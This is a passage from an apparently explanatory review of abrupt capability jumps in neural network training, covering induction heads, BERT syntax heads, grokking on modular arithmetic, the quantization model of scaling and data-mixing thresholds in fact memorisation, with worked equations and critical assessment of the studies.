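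In these experiments, the copying helped determine when the jump came, though earlier work had mostly treated it as easy. The jump came later when there were more possible labels, which slowed the copying, or more kinds of character, which slowed the matching.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a similar task mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their prompt contains N pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items again. Their simplified two-layer network has 28D² parameters, where D is the length of each item's vector, so it has 280,000 parameters when D = 100. They prove that training moves the network through only 19 dimensions, so 19 numbers fully describe its state at any point in training.

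The proof uses symmetry. If rotating all the item vectors leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, it must also leave the average parameter update unchanged, and very few patterns of weights satisfy that condition. The result holds exactly only if all weights start at zero and every update averages over all possible data. Real training meets neither requirement, but the weights of a network trained in the ordinary way had almost the predicted structure.

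Only three of the 19 numbers became large in their experiments. These correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues identified:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β matches the final item to the right label.
- γ sends the retrieved label to the output.

When the researchers let only these three numbers change, the circuit formed slightly sooner than before. They prove that in this reduced version γ always grows first, then β, then α. Even with untrained attention, γ helps a little, because averaging everything in the prompt gives a better answer than nothing. Only 1/N of that average is useful, so γ takes time proportional to N to grow. The signal for β is even weaker because the untrained first layer also spreads its attention across the prompt, so β takes time proportional to N². Once β and γ have grown, α has a strong signal and grows quickly.

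The total time for the circuit to form therefore grows with the square of the prompt's length, so doubling the number of pairs in a long prompt roughly quadruples it.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Ordinary text is less tidy than pairs of items and labels, but the timing turns out to be fairly regular there too. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on web text while varying the batch size B, the number of text sequences in each update, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. They fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads form:

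U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

For a batch of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For a batch of 512 such sequences, it gives about 780 updates, or 410 million tokens. With larger batches, the jump therefore comes after fewer updates but more tokens.

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. Part of that correlation arises because converting updates to tokens multiplies both numbers by the same B and C, which varied enormously between runs. Model size made no significant difference in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, which is more informative than the correlation.

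According to this formula, doubling the context size reduces the number of updates by about 35 percent, while Muşat and colleagues' result implies that longer prompts slow the circuit's formation. The two results are compatible. Discussing a similar disagreement with another study, Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context provides more tokens per update and more repeated word pairs, but also makes the right token harder to find. Muşat and colleagues' task isolates that difficulty, while in ordinary text the benefits seem to outweigh it.

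Aoyama and colleagues also found a threshold in the make-up of the training data, with model size and length of training held fixed. They generated artificial text from real word-pair statistics and controlled how often a token A recurs after an earlier [A][B], and how often B follows it again. When a tenth of tokens were such recurrences, induction heads formed if B followed at least 30 percent of the time, but not if it followed 10 or 20 percent.

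### Syntax heads in BERT

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied a different circuit in BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In a fully trained BERT, some heads attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might attend from "nests" to the adjective "ugly" and another from "nests" to the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues measured this structure by how accurately they could reconstruct a sentence's grammatical links from the attention weights alone.

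They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test made up of pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. The model is right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

The total loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of this drop, the attention structure appeared in a sudden spike. The structure then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and only after that did the BLiMP score turn sharply upwards. To locate these turning points, Chen and colleagues looked for the time t at which a curve f accelerates most, comparing its change over the next Δ steps with its change over the last Δ:

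[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This formula picks out a point even on a gentle curve, so it can show when a jump happened but not whether one did. The evidence for a jump is the steepness of the curves.

To test whether the structure causes the grammatical ability, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention to grammatical neighbours. The table shows averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the models received some further training for them.

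| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With the penalty in place throughout, neither the spike in structure nor the later rise in BLiMP clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar, but the scores support a weaker claim. Normal training raises the score 0.24 above guessing, and the penalty reduces that gain by 0.07, somewhat less than a third. Most of the measured ability remains without the jump, and they accept that the network eventually represents some of the grammar in other ways. The penalty may also hurt performance directly, since it discourages the network from using some of the most informative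 words in the sentence.

Rewarding the structure didn't improve the BLiMP score either, and it made the loss much worse. Chen and colleagues think the structure competes with another strategy, which emerges at about 6,000 steps when the structure is penalized. That would explain why a brief penalty helped slightly, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the penalty lasted too long, the spike didn't occur even after they removed it. The worst time to remove the penalty was in the middle of the transition to the other strategy, because the model then did worse on every measure.

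### Why these are not thresholds in model size

The jumps in Olsson and colleagues' training curves, and in BERT's, all happen during training. Finished models with at least two layers reach about the same level of in-context learning despite their different sizes. Chen and colleagues trained BERT at only one size, so their experiments can't show whether syntax heads appear only above a certain model size.

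A skill that appears suddenly during training can still seem to require a minimum model size if larger models also train on more data. Suppose a developer uses batches of 1,024 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. Under Aoyama and colleagues' formula, induction heads would form at about 820 million tokens. If the developer trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, models with fewer than 41 million parameters will finish training before the heads form. A graph of the finished models would show the skill appearing at 41 million parameters, although the cause would be the amount of training.

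### The four questions for attention circuits

The in-context learning score and BERT's loss are both continuous metrics. Aoyama and colleagues also tracked the right token's rank among the 50,257 in the vocabulary, which shows improvement long before the token ranks first. The rank also changed abruptly, slightly earlier than accuracy did. Chen and colleagues report that their transitions still appear under continuous metrics, and when plotted against the size of the weights instead of training steps.

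Researchers understand the induction circuit in small models down to the individual weights, and it forms during the same part of training as the jump. They know which words syntax heads attend to, but not how later layers turn that into grammatical judgements.

Clamping and blended keys both shift the timing of the induction jump, which is strong evidence that the circuit causes the jump in small networks. The penalty on BERT removes a jump, but it is a less precise intervention.

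Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with three seeds each and found that the heads formed at nearly the same point every time. The spike in BERT's attention structure also came at a consistent time in three runs. By contrast, only some seeds produce the ability to form questions, which a later section discusses.

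## Grokking on modular arithmetic: gradual progress behind a sudden jump

Small networks that learn modular arithmetic fit their training examples early, continue to fail on new problems for thousands of steps, and then learn to solve almost all of them. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. In the best-studied case, the circuit responsible had been growing for most of the delay, whereas induction heads form at about the same point in training as the jump they explain.

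In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around at a fixed value, the modulus, as the hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 is 2.

### Half a table of answers

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of operations, like multiplication tables. Their best-known run used division with a modulus of 97, which gives a table of 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries. They trained the network on a random half of the entries and tested it on the other half. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about which numbers were larger or next to each other.

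Training accuracy neared 100 percent in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The loss on the test half rose for most of the plateau, so the network was becoming more confident in wrong answers. The later rise in test accuracy may have lasted longer than the plateau in this run, although it looks steep on a logarithmic axis.

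The delay depends on the share of the table used for training. With a large share, training and test accuracy rise together. On a different table, for combining rearrangements of five objects, the network was trained on smaller shares. At around 25 to 30 percent, each percentage point cut from the share increased the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. Cutting the share from 30 to 25 percent would therefore make the wait five to eight times as long. For one complicated formula, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95 percent of the table.

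Weight decay also more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most of the other methods that Power and colleagues tried. This common technique shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss.

### Addition by rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what such a network computes after it has generalised. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotating around it.

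A modulus of 7 makes the steps easier to follow. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 after wrapping around.

1. The network represents each number as an angle. The number 5 is five sevenths of a full turn and 4 is four sevenths. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle: (−0.223, −0.975) for 5 and (−0.901, −0.434) for 4.
2. It combines the two angles using the standard formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. The new cosine is (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223, and the new sine is (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.975. These are the coordinates of two sevenths of a turn, the position of 2.
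3. For each possible answer c, it rotates back by c's angle and takes the cosine of what remains. The cosine is 1 if the rotation ends exactly at zero, and lower otherwise.
4. It does the same on circles where each number counts for two or three times the angle, and adds up the scores.

| Possible answer | Single angle | Double angle | Triple angle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
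| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.0** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Only the right answer scores highly on every circle. With a modulus of 113, a single circle would hardly separate neighbouring answers, because the right one would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The trained network used five circles, which multiply the basic angle by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

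Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. When they removed the five key frequencies (the multiples 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) from the network's output, performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else instead, the loss fell by 70 percent, so the rest of the output was evidently slightly harmful.

### What moves during the plateau

Once the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present in earlier copies of the network, using what they call progress measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output, so it measures how well the unfinished circuit would do alone. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network can do by memory alone.

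An epoch is one pass through the training pairs, and here each epoch was a single update.

| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

During the middle stage, the network gradually shifts from memory to rotation to answer the training pairs. Both methods give the right answers on those pairs, so the training loss stays flat. On unseen pairs, the memorising parts still produce wrong answers, which outweigh the output of the growing rotation circuit. The test loss falls suddenly only when weight decay removes the memorising parts, which the network no longer needs.

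Most of the change in the network's algorithm therefore happened before the test loss jumped. The weights also changed more gradually than the loss in the parity experiments that Barak describes. In the modular arithmetic network, however, the sum of the squared weights declined smoothly while the circuit formed, then sharply during cleanup, and the weights concentrated abruptly on the key frequencies.

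The progress measures are also hard to use during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI systems, points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the model saved earlier in training. Nobody could have computed this restricted loss during the run without already knowing the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

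A delayed jump also doesn't always involve a new circuit. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, which only fits the weights in a sum and has no other algorithm to switch to. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, studied how loss depends on the overall size of the weights, and used what they learned to produce grokking on images, language and molecules and to eliminate it on arithmetic tables.

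### Continuous learning or a first-order transition

Nanda and colleagues read grokking as continuous learning with a delayed payoff. On this reading, some internal quantity should improve before the test score does, and anything that makes memorising more or less costly should change the delay. Their experiments support both predictions. Weaker weight decay lengthened the delay, and without weight decay or some other regularisation their networks did not grok at all. (Power and colleagues' division run did grok without weight decay, though it trained on small random batches, and they suggest that this kind of noise also helps.)

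*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one and weight decay favours whichever is more efficient. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, while a generalising circuit needs the same weight for any number of them. Below a certain amount of data, weight decay should therefore favour memorising. Experiments confirmed two predictions of this account, that a network that has already grokked will go back to memorising if it then trains on too little data, and that a network trained on close to the threshold amount may generalise only partly.

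Several physicists instead treat grokking as a first-order transition, like boiling. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, model networks that have trained until their statistics stop changing, and study how this final state depends on the amount of data, the noise in training or the width of the network. They predict a threshold at which each neuron gains a second possible stable state. Just past the threshold, some neurons have specialised in the task and others have not, much as liquid and vapour coexist during boiling. Further past it, every neuron specialises. They also predict that the threshold becomes sharper as the system grows.

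In their main test, they trained 200 networks at each of several scales to learn a cubic formula, and the transition sharpened with scale as predicted. For modular addition, they solved the theory's equations numerically and found that as the noise decreases, the error stays constant and then falls by about 30 percent over a short range. But this version of the theory uses every possible pair as training data, leaving none unseen. It can therefore explain how the network comes to represent the task, but not the gap between training and test accuracy that defines grokking.

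The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because Rubin and colleagues describe a jump in the final state as data or noise varies, while Nanda and colleagues describe one run over time. A first-order transition could also look gradual if neurons switch one at a time, because the average over the network would change smoothly even though each neuron is in one state or the other. Looking for a gap between the two states in individual neurons would test this.

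Two papers from 2026 test whether the jump sharpens as the system grows, using the modulus as the system's size. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) finds strong evidence against a smooth change in modular addition. It leaves open whether the transition is first-order, because results from different seeds did not form the two clusters expected if two states coexist. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula in which the width of the transition shrinks as a power of the modulus, and compares its theory with 350 runs. The sharpening may be real, but a larger modulus means a larger table to learn, so these results are weak evidence about what happens when developers enlarge a language model.

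### Grokking in language model pretraining

Networks trained on modular arithmetic grok after thousands of passes over a small table. Language models usually train on each text about once, so there is less opportunity for a long period of pure memorising.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) provide the main evidence from a model of practical size. They tested ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low. They report "local grokking", in which the loss on a group of training texts levels off and accuracy on similar test questions jumps later. These jumps did not happen across the whole model at once, and groups that the model memorised later also took longer to show them.

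The leaps are weaker evidence than they appear because Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the step from which the model answered them consistently correctly. Each group's accuracy is therefore bound to reach a high level at that step. "Memorised" is also a loose term here, because the loss on a text can be low before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called such low loss generalisation.

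OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer sends a token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After the loss had levelled off, similar texts increasingly took similar routes through the experts. The similarity of these routes tracked test accuracy much better than the loss did, with correlations of at least 0.92 in absolute value. However, ten copies is a very small sample, and any two quantities that drift steadily over training will correlate strongly.

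Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise the OLMoE study for fine-tuning each copy before testing it, which makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the gains. In their own study, models of 35 to 130 million parameters chose between acceptable and unacceptable sentences from BLiMP. The researchers split the sentences by whether their key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. Accuracy reached 80 percent earlier on the familiar phrases in five of six grammatical patterns, and the lag was larger than random splits of the sentences would explain. Random splits don't control for other reasons that phrases found in ordinary text may be easier, such as having more common words. The models are also much smaller than full-size ones, and the study covers only the first 2,000 training steps.

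There is some evidence that particular skills generalise late in pretraining, but no one has shown the long, model-wide delay seen on arithmetic tables. Hidden progress can occur without that delay. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks saw each example only once and performed badly on both training and test data, but they built up useful internal features before their performance suddenly rose.

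### How many small steps make a smooth curve

A language model has to learn a huge number of skills, and if each one arrived suddenly, the total loss might still be smooth. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn this idea into an explanation of scaling laws. They make three assumptions:

- Prediction depends on separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and a model has either learned a given quantum or not.
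- Models learn the most useful quanta first.
- The frequency with which text requires each quantum follows a power law.

In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one quantum. Rank the quanta from most to least used, and let p_k be the share of tokens that need the k-th:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that learning a quantum reduces the loss by g on the tokens that need it. A model that has learned the first n quanta still pays g on all the tokens that need a later one, so its loss above the floor is

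g · (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ g · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))

The approximation replaces the sum with the area under the curve x^−(α+1) from n onwards, which is n^−α/α.

With α = 1, the kth quantum's share of tokens is 1/k² divided by 1.645. The first quantum matters for 61 percent of tokens, the second for 15 percent and the tenth for 0.6 percent. The remaining loss is 5.8 percent of g after 10 quanta, 0.60 percent after 100 and 0.061 percent after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in quanta reduces the remaining loss about tenfold, which is a power law. Every quantum still arrives in a single step, but the thousandth affects fewer than one token in a million, so its step would be too small to see in the total loss.

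Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta learned is then proportional to the number of parameters, and the loss falls with the same exponent, α. They also assume that a model needs to see a fixed number of examples of each quantum to learn it. Rare quanta then require disproportionately more text, so the exponent for data is smaller, α/(α+1). With α = 1, ten times the parameters would reduce the remaining loss tenfold, but ten times the data would reduce it only about threefold.

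The researchers first tested the model on artificial data with 500 parity tasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, and the average loss over all tasks fell smoothly. A smooth scaling law can therefore consist of many sudden changes. However, the researchers built the separate tasks into the data, so the experiment can't show that ordinary text has the same structure.

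The model also suggests why scores on some benchmark tasks jump and others don't. If the quanta a task needs have similar frequencies, language models acquire them at similar sizes and the score rises steeply. The score rises gradually if the frequencies are spread out.

### Hidden breakthroughs

When many skills affect the same token, even that token's loss can be smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate the skills by looking at how the weights move. Between two saved copies of a network, the weights move a certain distance in a space with one dimension per parameter. The researchers split that movement into a limited set of directions, chosen because the loss curves most strongly along them. For each token, they estimate how much of the change in loss came from each direction:

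change in loss along a direction ≈ slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved in it

The method adds a correction for curvature. It groups tokens whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction, because they probably depend on the same skill.

The first test used a network of 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1, since at most 51 percent of the tokens in any group involved a carry. Splitting the loss by direction produced one group in which 97 percent did. About 35 percent of these groups had their turning point after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat. Ordinary loss curves gave no groups with turning points that late.

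In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as the use of "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Some groups changed suddenly along one direction while their total loss remained smooth.

Kangaslahti and colleagues locate breakthroughs with the acceleration formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT, so the 35 percent figure counts turning points rather than sharp jumps. Along some directions, one group's loss rose as another's fell, so a sudden gain in one direction does not necessarily make the model suddenly better at anything.

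### How well the model fits real text

The staggered token-level drops that Wang and colleagues measured are what we would expect from the quantization model. Michaud and colleagues' results across model sizes were more mixed. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia, a family of open models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the embeddings). The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes.

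They call the second kind of token polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes, and suppose that several quanta affect each one. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since one can describe any smooth curve as a sum of enough small steps. They acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, since there was only one run per size.

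A more demanding test is whether the quanta have the predicted frequencies. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. Many groups made sense as skills, such as continuing a numbered list. Group size fell roughly as a power of rank, with an exponent of −1.24, while the models' loss curve implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the values are compatible. But the test is weak, because small differences in the exponent imply large differences in loss. Learning ten times as many quanta reduces the remaining loss by 17 percent if the exponent is −1.08, compared with 42 percent if it is −1.24.

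Later papers raise further objections. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that these quanta often don't correspond to recognisable skills. It also criticises the model for treating skills as independent when many build on others. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists other possible explanations for a power law besides discrete skills, based on the geometry and statistics of the data.

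Researchers still use the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives from it a scaling law in which parameters and data jointly limit the number of skills, whereas the original treated them as separate limits. On present evidence, some skills in real text do arrive in steps, but it is still an assumption that all of them do.

### The four questions for grokking

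Test loss, a continuous metric, drops abruptly when accuracy rises, so exact-match scoring didn't create the jump. The restricted loss, also continuous, starts to fall thousands of epochs earlier.

Grokking on modular arithmetic has the most completely understood mechanism of any case in the debate. Its timing is unusual because the jump occurs when training removes the memorising parts, not when the circuit first appears.

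The jump depends on how the network is trained. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without regularisation, and with enough training data the gap between training and test loss disappeared. These interventions affect the whole network, so they are less specific than clamping one part of an induction circuit.

Nanda and colleagues trained models on their main task with five random seeds, and all five grokked. Power and colleagues used three to seven seeds per setting and found that the time to generalise depended strongly on the share of the data used for training.

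The evidence concerns training time and, to a lesser extent, the amount of data, so it gives no reason to expect the same pattern over model size. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), task scores that jumped from one model size to the next rose gradually while each model trained.

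## Memorising facts from mixed data: a threshold in model size

The jumps in attention circuits and in grokking happen while a single network trains. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a jump in fact memorisation between finished models of different sizes, and traced it to the make-up of the training text. One would have expected memorisation to increase smoothly with model size.

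When a transformer trains only on material to memorise, the amount it can store is proportional to its number of parameters. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) measured the total bits memorised by the end of training and found this proportionality in one-layer and twelve-layer networks, even on sequences with no statistical structure. Allen-Zhu and Li put the rate at about two bits per parameter, according to *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026). On this evidence, a model trained this way with half the parameters should know half as many facts, and even the smallest model should learn some. Language models, however, usually train on a little dense factual text mixed into a large amount of web text, and Gu and colleagues found that the proportionality can fail on such mixtures.

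### Biographies mixed into web text

The researchers generated biographies of invented people, with details such as a birth date and an employer. These facts appeared nowhere else, so counting correct answers shows how much a model memorised. The researchers mixed the biographies into web text, with biographies making up a share r of the training data, and trained models with the Pythia architecture, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main runs used 32 billion tokens. However, the comparison across sizes covers only 14 to 410 million parameters, and the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters saw only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively.

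With r fixed, models below a critical size memorised very few of the biographies, and models above it memorised most of them. There was also a threshold in r for a given size. The 70-million-parameter models scored near zero at every share up to 0.25, although a quarter of 32 billion tokens is 8 billion tokens of biographies. The 410-million-parameter models scored near zero up to 0.3 and about 80 percent at 0.4. (This doesn't mean that larger models need a larger share. A fact's frequency depends on how many people the biographies describe as well as on r, so thresholds in r are comparable only for the same set of biographies.)

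Longer training did not help models below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended one 70-million-parameter run to 512 billion tokens, over 7,000 tokens per parameter, and accuracy stayed near zero. A 410-million-parameter run four times the usual length gave the same result. If the models had simply seen too little data, longer training would have improved them, so the obstacle seems to be model size.

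The jump also appears in the loss on held-out text, so it is not caused by exact-match scoring. Accuracy starts to rise from near zero at a fairly definite point, but it then climbs over a range of shares. In a series of 70-million-parameter models, averaged over three seeds, accuracy at successively larger shares was 0.8, 7, 28, 40 and 58 percent.

Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold pattern when the added text taught models a procedure for calculating the slope of a line through two points.

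### Deriving the critical size

Gu and colleagues compare a model to someone trying to fit the most valuable load into a knapsack. The model has limited capacity, and it reaches the lowest total loss by using each part of that capacity where it reduces the loss most.

The loss formula from the first section makes this concrete. Suppose a model has p parameters, of which x store biographical facts and the rest serve web text. Its total loss is

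loss = r·(F − v·x) + (1 − r)·(W + a/(p − x)^i)

F is the loss on the biographies when the model knows none of the facts, and each parameter used for facts reduces this loss by v. If every person appears equally often, v is the same for every fact. W is the lowest possible loss on web text, and a and i are the constants for model size from the scaling law. The formula leaves out the penalty for limited data, so it describes a model that has trained for as long as is useful.

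One more parameter used for facts reduces the total loss by r·v, however many facts the model already knows. One more parameter used for web text reduces it by (1 − r)·a·i/(p − x)^(i+1), which shrinks as the model grows. In a small model the return on web text is higher, so the best allocation gives the facts nothing. Setting x to zero and making the two returns equal gives the critical size, p*:

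p* = [(1 − r)·a·i / (r·v)]^(1/(i+1))

Suppose, for example, that each million parameters used for facts lowers the loss on the biographies by 0.01. With r = 0.1, this lowers the total loss by 0.001. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a = 482 and i = 0.348, using another million parameters for web text lowers the total loss by about 0.0025 in a model of 100 million parameters, so web text is the better use. In a model of 400 million, it lowers the total loss by only 0.0004, less than a million used for facts. The two uses lower the total loss equally at 196 million parameters.

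| Share of biographies (r) | Return on a million parameters used for facts | Critical size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 72 million |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 196 million |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.2 billion |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 6.5 billion |

When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, so the relationship is a power law. With these constants, a share ten times smaller raises the critical size about 5.5 times. The critical share falls as p^−(i+1), so doubling the number of parameters divides the share a model needs by about 2.5.

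### A change of slope that looks like a step

Above the critical size p*, extra parameters go to the facts, because using them there now reduces the loss more than using them on the rest of the data. If storing all the facts takes h parameters, a model with p parameters knows a fraction (p − p*)/h of them, until that fraction reaches 1. The fraction is therefore 0 up to p*, then rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. Its slope changes suddenly at p*, but the fraction itself does not jump.

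How steep the rise looks depends on h. If h is 20 million and p* is 196 million, a model with 196 million parameters memorises none of the facts, one with 206 million memorises half and one with 216 million memorises all of them. On a logarithmic axis from 14 million to 6.9 billion, that rise takes up less than 2 percent of the width and would look like a vertical line. If h is 200 million, the rise spans a doubling in model size.

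Gu and colleagues say that the best allocation can change discontinuously, but their theorem is weaker. It shows that the best possible predictor of limited capacity learns none of the facts below one size and all of them above another, and that the gap between those sizes equals the total information in the facts. Within the gap, the share of facts learned may jump, but the theorem does not require it to. With a smooth power law for web text and facts of equal value, the share rises gradually. In physicists' terms, this resembles a continuous transition more than boiling, with the share of facts known as the order parameter. The steady climb in the 70-million-parameter series fits that description.

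A procedure such as calculating a slope could behave differently. If half of the procedure is useless and the whole takes a fixed number of parameters, the network gains nothing until it has room for the whole procedure. The best allocation of parameters would then change in one step as model size increases, which would be a true discontinuity. Gu and colleagues derived their result for separate facts, so it does not establish this for the slope task.

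### Raising the frequency of each fact

The formula suggests two ways to help a small model without adding more biographical text, and Gu and colleagues tried both. The value of storing a fact depends on how often it comes up, so v rises if the same number of tokens repeats fewer facts or states each one more briefly.

They first removed a random part of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, keeping r the same. In the example above with r = 0.1, keeping a quarter of the people would quadruple v and lower the critical size from 196 to 70 million parameters. A model of 100 million parameters, which would have learned nothing from the full set, could then learn some or all of the remaining quarter. However, it can't learn anything about the people left out.

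The other method adds shorter rephrasings of the biographies to the mixture. If a rephrasing takes a third of the tokens, each fact can appear three times as often within the same token budget, without removing any biographies. Both methods improved memorisation when biographies made up a small share of the mixture. This supports the idea that how often each fact appears matters, not just how much text is devoted to facts.

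### Rare tasks in larger models

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent test in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They first studied small networks that learn a mixture of regression tasks, each made up of separate features, and proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's importance within that task.

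Suppose task A makes up 92 percent of the data and task B 8 percent, and that the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The utilities for A begin 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.058, and those for B begin 0.08 and 0.02. A network of width 3 therefore learns three features of A and none of B. A network of width 4 also learns B's first feature, which removes 61 percent of the loss on B. A network needs width 8 to learn B's second feature. The order in which features are added follows the same principle as Gu and colleagues' allocation, but here the features are indivisible, so the loss on the rare task falls in steps.

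Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models, an open family of language models, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks, a comparison and modular addition, at controlled frequencies as low as one example every ten batches. Each task used 100 arbitrary tokens, and they kept half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and only larger models that saw modular addition often enough grokked it.

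This confirms that the model size needed to learn something depends on how often it appears in the data, and extends the finding from memorised facts to rules that generalise to unseen pairs. It doesn't confirm a sharp threshold, because the five models increased in size by 3 to 15 times at each step, which is too coarse to distinguish a jump from a gradual improvement.

The researchers also found that the spacing of a task's examples affects how well a model learns it, which the knapsack account leaves out. They held the task's overall frequency constant but changed the spacing, so that a model saw one example in every batch, or 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Models with longer gaps between examples had a higher loss on the task. In the regression experiments, narrow networks learned a little of the rare task each time it appeared and lost it before the next time, while wide networks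 kept enough to build on.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to interference. Parameter updates for common text disturb the parameters that the rare task needs, but these updates become weak in a larger network because it has enough room for common text. To test this, they measured how much the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction that would improve the comparison task, in the neurons most involved in that task. A value of 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with large swings between batches, and almost exactly 0 in the billion-parameter model.

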